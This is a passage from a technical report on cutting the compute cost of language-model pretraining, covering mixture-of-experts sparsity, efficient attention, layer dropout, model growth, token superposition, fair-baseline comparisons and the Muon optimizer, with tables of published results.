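Sparsity also changes how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and number of training tokens. Tian and colleagues fitted the best split for dense models and for MoE models with 7.8% of experts active. They measured model size in FLOPs per token, which can be divided by 6 to get an equivalent number of active parameters.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
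|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | Dense | 0.76 billion | 22 billion | 29 |
| 10²⁰ | MoE | 0.49 billion | 34 billion | 68 |
| 10²² | Dense | 9.3 billion | 180 billion | 19 |
| 10²² | MoE | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 63 |

The budgets in the fit went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the figures for 10²² are extrapolations. At 10²² FLOPs, the optimal ratio for dense models is close to the familiar 20 tokens per parameter, and the ratio for MoE models is about three times as high, at 63 tokens per active parameter. Measured against the MoE ratio, Beam's 1,017 tokens per active parameter amount to 16-fold overtraining, rather than the 50-fold given by the dense ratio. Beam is sparser than the models in the fit, so its optimum is probably higher still. Microsoft AI considers the 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter in most of its architecture tests close to optimal.

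The best batch size changes too. Tian and colleagues found that at large compute budgets, it is much larger for MoE models than for dense ones, because each expert learns from only a fraction of the tokens. In a batch of 50 million tokens, each of Beam's experts processes about 1.6 million on average. This may partly explain why developers now use batches that would have looked wasteful in 2020.

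### What experts cost in time

An inactive expert requires no arithmetic but still takes up memory. Beam's parameters fill about a trillion bytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, while an Nvidia B200 chip holds about 180 billion bytes. Gradients and the optimizer's running averages need several times more memory than the parameters. Developers therefore place different experts on different chips, which must send each token's data to its experts and back in every MoE layer.

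For Beam, the traffic can reach 16 million bytes per token. A token's vector has 5,120 numbers and takes about 10,000 bytes, so sending it to eight experts and returning eight results moves up to 164,000 bytes per layer. That comes to 8 million bytes over 49 layers, and the backward pass doubles this. Each expert also receives only a few of the tokens, so the chips perform many small, inefficient matrix multiplications. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate a chip's speed by up to ten times.

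Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon asked how this should change a model's design. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs and combined it with a model of training speed based on measurements of individual operations. They define sparsity as the share of parameters, rather than experts, that a token does not use. Judged on FLOPs alone, the sparsest model in their range was again the best choice, but on 512 chips it would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts into the smallest pieces they considered would multiply the time per FLOP by 2.66.

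When they fixed the number of chips and days instead of FLOPs, the best sparsity was between 91.5% and 96.3%. Beam, at 95.3%, is within that range, and MAI-Base-1, at about 96.5%, is just above it. Fixing chips and days therefore limits how sparse a model should be, but the best models in their search were still very sparse.

They then trained four of the designs on 64 chips. The last two columns show model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) relative to the fastest of the four.

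| Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Predicted relative MFU | Measured relative MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 128 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 128 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 126-billion-parameter model at first needed fewer FLOPs than the 250-billion-parameter model to reach a given loss, but the larger model ran 1.2 times as many FLOPs per second on the same hardware. The larger model therefore took the lead much earlier when the two were compared by hardware time. Sarkar and colleagues present this as the reversal they had predicted. It only weakly supports the idea that sparsity is slow, because the larger model was also the sparser one. The smaller model was slower mainly because its experts were half as wide.

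The 250-billion-parameter model and the 66-billion-parameter model with 8.5 billion active parameters differ only in the number of experts, so they make a cleaner comparison. Having four times as many experts lowered the measured MFU by 8%, while the speed model had predicted 36%. If the speed model overestimates the drop more generally, the best sparsity for a fixed number of chip-hours is higher than the calculations suggest.

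Better engineering can also recover much of the lost time. Sarkar and colleagues tested models with up to 18 billion active parameters and found that changing only how a model was divided across chips changed its MFU by a factor of up to 3.1. The fastest layouts exchanged tokens between experts within a single server, where the links are fast, and split each batch into enough pieces to keep successive groups of layers busy. Reflection reached 92.3% goodput towards the end of Beam's run on 6,144 chips.

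By these figures, MoE models still take much less time to train than dense models, as well as far fewer FLOPs. If a dense model ran at an MFU of 40% and an MoE model at 20% (roughly what Beam and MAI-Base-1 achieved), a sevenfold saving in FLOPs would become a 3.5-fold saving in chip-hours.

### Letting tokens skip layers

An MoE model uses the same amount of computation on every token, even the easy ones. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) lets the amount vary. In some layers, a router scores all the tokens in a sequence, and only the k highest-scoring ones go through attention and the feed-forward network. The others skip the layer, leaving their vectors unchanged. If half the layers processed only an eighth of the tokens, the forward pass would take about 56% of the usual computation.

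Because k is fixed in advance, the total computation is predictable even though the router selects different tokens each time. This suits chips, which work best when matrices have a known size. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) describes a model without this fixed budget, in which a gate determines how many middle layers each token skips.

Raposo and colleagues' models matched ordinary ones trained with the same FLOPs and for the same time. They needed fewer FLOPs per forward pass and could generate text more than 50% faster. The advantage at equal training compute is therefore mostly that the model needs less compute to run, whereas MoE lowers the training compute itself.

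During training, the router can compare a token with those that come after it. When the model is generating text, the later tokens don't exist yet, so the software has to predict whether a token would have been among the top k.

Unlike MoE, mixture-of-depths has not become a standard part of large language models. Beam, for example, sends every token through all 52 of its layers. Developers could still combine mixture-of-depths with MoE, since the two are compatible in principle.

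### Attention over long contexts

MoE layers reduce the computation that depends on parameters, but comparing tokens with one another still takes more computation as the text gets longer. Developers have three main ways to reduce this second kind of computation.

Local attention limits each token's attention to a fixed distance back. In Beam, five out of every six layers are local, with a window of 512 tokens, and the sixth is global and covers the whole text. MAI-Base-1 uses the same pattern. Information from far back reaches a token through the global layers, and the local layers then process it.

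Sparse attention lets a token attend to any part of the text, but only to a limited number of positions. In one version, a small network scores all the earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to the few thousand with the highest scores. The scoring still takes more work as the text grows, but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

Linear attention avoids comparing tokens in pairs. In ordinary attention, each earlier token j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, and the current token has a query vector q. The layer compares q with every key, exponentiates the results and uses them to weight the values. Without the exponential, the output can be rearranged:

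Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix that doesn't depend on q, so the layer can keep it as a running total, add one term for each new token, and multiply it by q. With vectors of 128 numbers, this takes about as much computation as ordinary attention to 128 tokens, however long the text is. But a matrix of fixed size has to summarise everything so far, so exact details from far back can get lost. Many designs therefore keep some layers of full attention.

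Beam's dimensions show how much computation local attention saves. Beam has 48 attention heads of 128 dimensions each, or 6,144 in all. In each layer, training takes 12 × 6,144 attention FLOPs for each pair of tokens. A token attends to half the sequence on average in a global layer and to about 512 tokens in a local layer. The table gives billions of training FLOPs per token, assuming exactly a sixth of the layers are global.

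| Sequence length | Parameter matrices | Attention, all layers global | Attention, Beam's pattern | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 140 | 31 | 7 | 14% |
| 131,072 | 140 | 251 | 44 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,917 | 321 | 78% |

At a million tokens, the global layers account for nearly all of the remaining attention computation, and their share grows with the length of the text. If each of these layers attended to only 2,048 selected tokens, attention would fall from 321 billion to about 3 billion FLOPs per token, not counting the computation needed to select those tokens.

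The saving in pretraining is much smaller than in the last row, because developers do most pretraining on short sequences. Microsoft AI used sequences of 16,384 tokens for most of MAI-Base-1's training. The final phase used sequences of about 262,000 tokens and covered only 150 billion tokens in total. Efficient attention matters more in that phase and when people use the model on long documents.

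Models with mostly local attention can do well on demanding tests. Reflection reports that Beam comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long texts. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 solves 52.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro and 94.5% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. But these models differ from competing models in data, size and later training as well as in attention, so their scores can't show how much the local layers reduce quality, if at all. Measuring that would require training two models with the same recipe, except that one uses full attention in every layer, and comparing their losses on long texts.

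## Making part of the training run cheaper

Developers can use less computation in some training steps and still finish with an ordinary model, whereas a mixture-of-experts model keeps its unusual design after training. They can train on shorter sequences at first, skip layers at random, start with a small model and enlarge it, or feed in several tokens at a time. Each method ends with normal or nearly normal training so that the finished model works at its full sequence length, depth and size.

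If a fraction f of the training steps each use a fraction c of the usual FLOPs, the run saves a fraction f × (1 − c) of its computation. For example, halving the computation in the first half of a run saves 25%. A small rise in the final loss can cancel the whole saving, because on the curve for ordinary next-token models described earlier, lowering the loss by 1% took about 18% more compute.

### Shorter sequences and packing

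In a standard model with a width of 4,096, attention adds about 17% to the training FLOPs per token for sequences of 8,192 tokens, but only 2% for sequences of 1,024. Training on the short sequences for the first 70% of the tokens and the long ones for the rest cuts the run's total FLOPs by about 9%. Each early batch needs eight times as many sequences to keep the number of tokens per step the same.

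The saving is larger for models that must handle very long texts. Beam's design takes about 25% more FLOPs per token on sequences of 131,072 tokens than on sequences of 16,384, even though most of its layers use local attention. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both lengthened their training sequences in stages. A model trained mostly on short sequences may have little chance to learn to use information from far back in a text, so the final stage has to last long enough to teach this.

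Short documents also waste computation when each one gets its own sequence. All the sequences in a batch normally have the same length, so the developer has to fill the leftover space with padding, meaningless tokens that the chips still process. Packing avoids this by putting several documents in one sequence. For example, documents of 500, 1,200 and 2,300 tokens fit together in a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

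| | One document per sequence | Packed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 4 | 2 |
| Positions processed | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Real tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Padding | 8,384 (51%) | 192 (2%) |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, processing the padding in the unpacked version takes 6 × 8 billion × 8,384, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and contributes nothing to training. The usual estimate of 6ND leaves out this computation if D counts only real tokens, and the waste then appears as low hardware utilisation.

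Tokens in one packed document can also attend to tokens in another, which is rarely useful. Engineers can block this with a mask. If the attention software skips the blocked pairs, it compares about 3.5 million pairs of tokens instead of 8 million in the three-document sequence.

Pretraining teams usually pack documents by joining them end to end and cutting the stream at fixed intervals, which leaves almost no padding but splits some documents. Packing is therefore part of a competent baseline, and a method that beats only a padded baseline may save no computation compared with usual practice.

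### Skipping layers at random

A transformer layer adds its output f(x) to the vector x that it receives, so the software can skip a layer by passing x on unchanged. In layer dropout, it does this at random. At each layer, every sequence in the batch has a probability p of skipping the layer. If the layer does run, the result is

x + f(x)/(1 − p)

Dividing the layer's output f(x) by 1 − p keeps its average contribution the same. If the probability p of skipping the layer is 0.2, the layer contributes 1.25 × f(x) when it runs, which is 80% of the time, so the average is f(x). After training, every layer runs and no rescaling is needed. Ordinary dropout rarely saves time because chips can't skip scattered operations efficiently. Mixture-of-depths also skips layers, but a trained router chooses which tokens skip each one.

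Most developers of large language models stopped using dropout of any kind in pretraining. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) argue that layer dropout, which skips random layers during training, is worth trying again. They ran more than 2,400 experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters, mostly at 20 tokens per parameter. To compensate for the skipped layers, they rescaled by dividing by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. Earlier software often left out this step or applied it differently. With the rescaling, the best learning rate, weight decay and batch size hardly changed between moderate dropout rates, so the team didn't have to retune them for each rate.

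Their best recipe skips later layers more often than earlier ones and reduces all the rates to zero over the run. For layer ℓ, counting from 0 in a model with L layers, the rate at step t of T is

p = p_max × ℓ/(L − 1) × (1 − t/T)

The probability of skipping a layer, averaged over all layers, is half of p_max, and averaging over time halves it again, so a p_max of 0.8 saves 20% of the computation in the layers. At the start of such a run, a sequence passes through 60% of the layers on average and through the last layer a fifth of the time.

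The dropout schedule matters a lot. An ordinary 906-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.953. With 20% of the layers' computation removed, the loss was 1.983 under the best recipe, 2.008 with the same constant dropout rate for all layers, and 2.090 when the rates rose during training. The loss was also higher when a whole batch skipped a layer, and when attention and the feed-forward network dropped out separately. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that the noise from dropout helps the model explore early in training, and that it must fade for the parameters to settle.

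They report saving up to 25% of training FLOPs with similar or lower loss. The table below shows their results for the best recipe at high dropout rates. The last column is a rough estimate of the compute multiplier, interpolated from the losses of their ordinary models. The estimate includes the compute used by the output layer, which dropout never skips.

| Parameters | FLOPs saved in the layers | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, layer dropout | Estimated multiplier |
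|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 20% | 2.294 | 2.361 | 0.7 |
| 503 million | 20% | 2.110 | 2.147 | 0.9 |
| 906 million | 20% | 1.953 | 1.983 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 15% | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.4 |
| 3.9 billion | 20% | 1.732 | 1.745 | 1.0 |
| 8.2 billion | 25% | none reported | 1.663 | |

The headline saving of 25% comes from the 8.2-billion-parameter model, and there is no ordinary model of the same size to compare it with. At 3.9 billion parameters, the higher loss cancels nearly all of the saving. The 1.8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the ordinary model, but it scored lower on nine of eleven benchmarks and the same on the other two, so its lower loss may be partly luck.

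Milder dropout is safer, since a 10% saving raised the loss of the 906-million-parameter model by only 0.1%, for a multiplier of about 1.07. The increase in loss for a given saving also shrank as models grew from 271 to 906 million parameters, which is the best reason to expect larger models to benefit more. In longer runs, the loss typically stayed within 0.5% of the ordinary model's, but at the scale of the two largest ordinary models, a 0.5% difference in loss is equivalent to about 11% of the compute.

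There is a stronger case for using layer dropout to make the finished model faster. A model trained to work with missing layers can draft text using only some of its layers, then check the draft with all of them. This made the 3.9-billion-parameter model 1.54 times as fast at generating text, while the model trained without layer dropout gained only 2%. The team did not test the method on mixture-of-experts models, which limits its usefulness to most large developers for now.

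### Growing a small model into a large one

With falling dropout rates, a model in effect becomes deeper as it trains. Developers can do the same thing more directly by training a small model and then enlarging it. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) gives the cost of doing this within a single run. If the model has N_small parameters for the first τ of T steps and N_large after that, with B tokens per step, training takes

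6B × (τ × N_small + (T − τ) × N_large)

Using a half-size model for the first 40% of the steps therefore saves 20% of the FLOPs.

The simplest way to make a model deeper is stacking, which copies the whole sequence of layers and places the copy on top. A model with layers 1, 2 and 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Another way is to place each copy next to its original, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), a paper on growing mixture-of-experts models, found that the second method works better for models already trained for a long time. By then the layers have specialised, and stacking feeds the nearly finished output of the last layer into a copy of the first, which was trained to process raw input. Earlier work favoured stacking, but mostly tested it early in training, when layers still resemble one another.

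To make a model wider, developers can split its neurons, the units that each compute one number in a vector. If a neuron feeds the next layer with a weight of 0.6, two copies with weights of 0.3 each have the same effect, so the wider model starts with the same predictions and loss as the small one. Identical copies would receive identical updates and never learn different things from each other, so developers usually add a little noise.

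*Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) argued that enlarging a model should keep its loss the same, and that the loss should then fall as fast as it would in a large model trained normally to that point. The method therefore converts the optimizer's running averages and the learning-rate schedule along with the parameters. It saved up to 22% of the compute needed to train the large model from scratch.

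*InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a similar figure. It compares a series of mixture-of-experts models trained normally with a series that started shallow and grew by stacking layers, using the same data and learning-rate schedule. The grown models reached the same loss with about 20% less compute, including the compute used before they grew, which is a multiplier of 1.25. But the team fitted both curves with the same exponent, which forces the percentage saved to be the same at every scale, so the fit can't show whether the saving shrinks in larger runs. Tests in 2023 had found no saving from stacking or dropping layers, as the next section discusses.

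Developers can also start a larger model from a small one that they or someone else has finished training, which is called warm-starting. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) studied when this helps, using models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters that differed only in width. Their method multiplies the small model's parameters by 0.4, puts them in the corner of a larger matrix of zeros and adds random noise to the whole matrix.

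This spoils the small model's predictions at first, but the enlarged model recovers within a few steps and then does better than one enlarged by splitting neurons. Measurements of the parameter matrices suggest that splitting does worse because copied neurons do not easily become different from one another, so the split model still makes less use of its added capacity. Shrinking the old parameters also gives the new ones more influence.

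Enlarging a model too much removes the benefit, because the inherited parameters become a small part of the whole. Mallik and colleagues estimated how much a model could be enlarged and still keep the benefit, for a target size of 287 million parameters. About a sixth of the way through a run of 20 tokens per parameter, models enlarged by a factor of up to 12 were ahead of one trained from scratch. By the end of the run, the limit had fallen to a factor of about 4, with a large margin of error.

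These figures leave out the compute used to train the small model. Training compute grows with the square of model size if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, so a half-size model takes a quarter as much compute as the large one. Warm-starting from it reduces total compute only if it saves more than 25% of the large run. When Mallik and colleagues included the small model's compute, the limit after a sixth of the run fell from 12 to 8. Warm-starting no longer had any advantage at their two largest budgets, the larger of which covered the full run.

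The gains also faded in longer runs. Mallik and colleagues recommend at most doubling the model's size if a developer can't test several growth factors, and warm-starting only for runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) adds that a small model is a less useful starting point if it has been trained for very long. Both results are discouraging for developers who train models on hundreds of tokens per parameter. The evidence is better for adding layers partway through a planned run, as the InfiX team did, than for reusing a finished model, though the two studies also differ in whether they added layers or width.

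### Reading several tokens at once

Early in training, a model is still learning which words tend to occur together, and it may not need to read every token separately for that. *Beyond Next Token Prediction* (Shao, Meng and Zhou, 2024) therefore divided the text into groups of K tokens for the first part of a run and averaged the token vectors in each group. The model processed each average as a single token and was trained to predict all K tokens of the next group. Ordinary training then followed, keeping the model's parameters.

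A group takes about as much computation as one token, so if a fraction λ of the text goes through the model in groups, the run takes

λ/K + 1 − λ

of the usual FLOPs. With K at 4 and λ at two thirds, this is exactly half. Shao and colleagues trained models on 360 billion tokens with these settings. At 370 million parameters, the loss was 2.368, compared with 2.392 for ordinary training with twice the FLOPs. At 2.7 billion parameters, it was 1.980 compared with 1.961. The advantage therefore shrank as the model grew, but for the smallest model it increased with the amount of text.

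Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), at the AI company Nous Research, independently developed nearly the same method in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*. They call the groups bags because the model no longer receives the order of the tokens inside. The model predicts a single set of probabilities for the next bag, and the loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that bag. If the bag has four different tokens, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one quarter.

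Peng and colleagues kept the FLOPs per step constant and used the saving to train on more text. With bags of s tokens for a fraction r of the steps, the model trains on s × r + (1 − r) times as much text as usual. Using bags of six for 30% of the steps gives 2.5 times as much. When ordinary training begins, the loss typically jumps by 1 to 2 and recovers within a few thousand steps, according to Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*.

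| Model | Training | Steps | Tokens of text | Chip-hours (B200) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, dense | Ordinary | 20,000 | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| 3 billion, dense | Superposition | 20,000 | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| 3 billion, dense | Ordinary | 36,000 | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3 billion, dense | Ordinary | 50,000 | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| 10 billion, MoE | Ordinary | 125,000 | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
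| 10 billion, MoE | Superposition | 49,983 | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

Because every step for a given model takes the same FLOPs, the compute multiplier is the ratio of steps. It is 1.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model. For the mixture-of-experts model, which has about a billion active parameters, it is at least 2.5, since the loss was also slightly lower. The first quarter of that model's steps used bags of 16 tokens and covered 1.68 trillion of its 2 trillion training tokens. The model also scored higher on all four benchmarks in the main comparison, including 39.0% against 37.4% on MMLU.

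The savings are very large for such a simple change. However, the team trained only one pair of models at the largest size and tuned the learning rate only for models with 270 million and 600 million parameters. The best bag size also seemed to increase with model size, so a developer would have to find it again for a larger run.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the tables that link the vocabulary to the model's vectors with random numbers at the switch between phases. The 3-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.938, worse than ordinary training. This suggests that the method works only if the model keeps the same representation of each token through both phases. Other attempts to compress text during training often put new components between the phases, which may be why they showed no such gain.

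Superposition saves compute by using more text, so it suits only developers who have text to spare. The mixture-of-experts model trained with superposition needed 1.9 times as many tokens as the one trained the ordinary way to reach a similar loss. When the two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 105 billion tokens, ordinary training did better. A version that takes in single tokens but predicts bags also did better than ordinary training, though by less than the full method, and it needs no extra text. Nous Research suggests this version for developers who are short of data, but has not yet compared it with other ways of predicting several tokens.

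In October 2026, an isoFLOP study gave a more modest estimate of the gain. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models that read text as single bytes and models that read subword tokens, which average 4.6 bytes each. Some used superposition with bags of four for the first 30% of training. Some used hash embeddings, which add information about short runs of neighbouring bytes or tokens to each input vector. The researchers fitted a separate scaling law to each combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, with the best model size for each, these laws give the following losses in bits per byte:

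| Training | Subword models | Byte models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.070 | 1.147 |
| Hash embeddings | 1.070 | 1.131 |
| Superposition | 1.060 | 1.154 |
| Both | 1.056 | 1.121 |

Superposition alone slightly helped the subword models and slightly hurt the byte models. Four unordered bytes may be too little to identify a word, though differences this small could also come from errors in the fits. At equal FLOPs, the subword models did better than the byte models. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their byte models beat subword models with the same number of parameters, but those byte models used both techniques and more compute.

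For subword models, the improvement from superposition corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.2, far below the 2.5 that Peng and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of model size. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, where further steps lower the loss very slowly, so it needed many extra steps to match the model trained with superposition. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each method use its best model size. But the 3-billion-parameter model had a multiplier of 1.8 over an ordinary run of only about 25 tokens per parameter, so long training can't be the whole explanation. Larger bags and an untuned learning rate may account for some of the rest. A developer who has already chosen a small model and a long run has the most to gain from superposition, provided there is enough text.

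## Whether savings survive fair comparison and larger scale

Many savings shrink or disappear when someone other than the inventor tests them. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) compared six published methods with ordinary training, giving each the same amount of time. After 24 hours, none of the six had produced a model that was better at practical tasks than ordinary training had. Several of the original papers had compared a finished run with an unfinished one, and some of the real advantages faded as training continued.

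### Six methods and a finished baseline

Two of the six methods, layer stacking and layer dropping, reduce the computation in some training steps. Selective backprop and RHO loss are meant to save compute by choosing which examples to train on. Selective backprop runs the backward pass mainly on the examples with the highest loss, and RHO loss scores whole examples in much the way that Rho-1 later scored tokens. Lion and Sophia are optimizers whose inventors reported faster progress than with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models.

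Kaddour and colleagues trained two small models, T5-Base and a version of BERT with 120 million parameters, each on a single chip. They wanted to compare methods by time, but running times vary between machines and even between runs on the same machine, so they defined reference system time. This is the average time per step, measured over 1,000 steps on an agreed reference machine, multiplied by the number of steps in the real run. If a step takes 0.2 seconds on the reference machine, a run of 108,000 steps counts as six hours, whichever chips it ran on.

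These are the T5 scores on a set of written tasks after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Ordinary training was ahead of layer stacking after 24 hours, although stacking had scored higher after six hours than ordinary training did after twelve. A paper that compared them only over the first twelve hours could have reported that stacking halves the training time. Selecting examples did not lower the validation loss on any of three collections of text. On practical tasks, ordinary training did about as well even when the researchers ignored the time that selection takes.

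The original papers found savings largely because they compared new methods with ordinary training whose learning rate had not finished falling. Suppose a new method and ordinary training both run for 100,000 steps and end with the same loss, but the new method's steps take 20% less time. When the new method finishes, ordinary training is only at step 80,000. Under a cosine schedule, its learning rate is still about 10% of the peak and its loss has not yet made its final drop, so the new method looks better. A developer with only that much time would have planned an ordinary run of 80,000 steps, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tied every schedule to the time budget, and most of the gains vanished.

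Their conclusion applies to the versions they tested, in runs of at most a day. Their layer dropping skipped more layers as training went on, and Elhoushi and colleagues later found this to be much worse than skipping fewer as training went on. More recent stacking experiments by the InfiX team also found a saving of about 20%.

### How Muon works

Optimizers are the best-studied case, because a developer can swap the optimizer without changing the model or the data. AdamW treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

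Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, proposed an optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. In each training step, it does the following:

1. It adds the new gradient G to a fading sum of past gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is slightly below 1. This sum is the momentum, and it smooths out noise.
2. It divides M by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get a matrix X.
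3. It applies a Newton–Schulz iteration to X five times: X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.
4. It changes the parameters by W ← W − ηX, where η is the learning rate.

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The iteration leaves the directions alone and turns each singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Repeating this brings them all close to 1, which makes the matrix approximately orthogonal:

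| Iteration | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The strong direction starts fifty times as strong as the weak one and ends only 10% stronger. In language models a few directions usually dominate the gradient, so Muon probably helps by giving the others a larger share of each update. Developers normally keep AdamW for the vocabulary matrices and for parameters that don't form a matrix.

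The extra arithmetic is small. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is the smaller number, each iteration takes at most 6nm² FLOPs. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6nmB. Five iterations therefore add at most

extra share of FLOPs = 5m/B

For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, the extra share is 0.5%. In a mixture-of-experts model, B is the number of tokens that reach one expert. With Beam's dimensions, B is about 1.6 million tokens and the smaller side of each matrix is 2,560, so the extra share is 0.8%.

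The extra time can be far greater when large training runs split each matrix across many chips, because the iteration needs the whole matrix. *Dion* (2025) estimates that the first large-scale version of Muon, in which groups of chips repeat the same work, would have added 24 seconds to each of the million steps of the Llama run, or 278 days in total. *Dion3* (2026) attributes the Chinese laboratory Moonshot's success with Muon partly to the many small expert matrices in Moonshot's models and to its software, which happened to split the data in a way that suited the optimizer.

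Engineers have since removed most of this overhead. *DMuon* (2026) avoids the repeated work and reports average step times within 2% of AdamW's. *Gram Newton-Schulz* iterates on the smaller square matrix XXᵀ instead of X, which cuts the optimizer's time by up to half in trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models.

### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) adapted the Muon optimizer to large models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for each matrix. They then fitted scaling laws to compute-optimal runs with Muon and AdamW. They reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 0.519 times the FLOPs, a compute multiplier of 1.9. Moonshot also used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens.

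Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the large gains reported for new optimizers came from weak baselines. A common AdamW baseline uses the settings published for GPT-3. Changing only its learning rate made a model with about 100 million parameters train twice as fast. A new optimizer that halves the training compute against this baseline may therefore be no better than AdamW with a well-chosen learning rate.

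Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally thoroughly. For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through the settings until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. The optimizers needed very different settings. For example, Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a test that gives both the same value is unfair to one of them. With proper tuning, Lion came within 5% of AdamW's speed, far better than it did in the tests of Kaddour and colleagues.

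Muon's speedup over the tuned AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, average benchmark scores were nearly the same, 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also criticise the Moonshot study for sharing settings between optimizers and for relying on intermediate checkpoints. In their own runs, the curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell.

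Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the gain shrinks because the larger models were trained with bad settings. Tuning a large model as thoroughly as a small one takes too much computation, so researchers need rules for how the settings should change with size. They derived a learning-rate rule for each optimizer and found that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step should be inversely proportional to the model's width.

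With these rules, Muon's multiplier stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Muon's settings followed a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, the multiplier fell below 1.1 at the largest size. Halving or doubling the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models did not lower the loss.

| Test | Model sizes | Muon's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 |
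| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |

Qiu and colleagues have the better explanation of the decline. Wen and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate for larger models but not its weight decay setting, and they repeated the full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a loss only about 0.8% too high would be enough to reduce a multiplier from 1.3 to 1.1. But neither group tested models close to the size of current ones, and a constant multiplier over a sevenfold range of sizes is little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

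The length of the run also changes the ranking. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Soap and Kron, two other optimizers that work on whole matrices, overtook Muon at about 160 tokens per parameter. At about 320, Soap beat Muon at both model sizes they tried. Developers now train on hundreds of tokens per active parameter, so the optimizer that does best in a test at 20 may be the wrong one for them.

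Batch size also affects how optimizers compare. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that two optimizers designed to average out gradient noise did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to small batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, where noise is a larger problem. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW in very large batches, where both optimizers need extra tokens. That favours Muon in big runs, which use batches of tens of millions of tokens.

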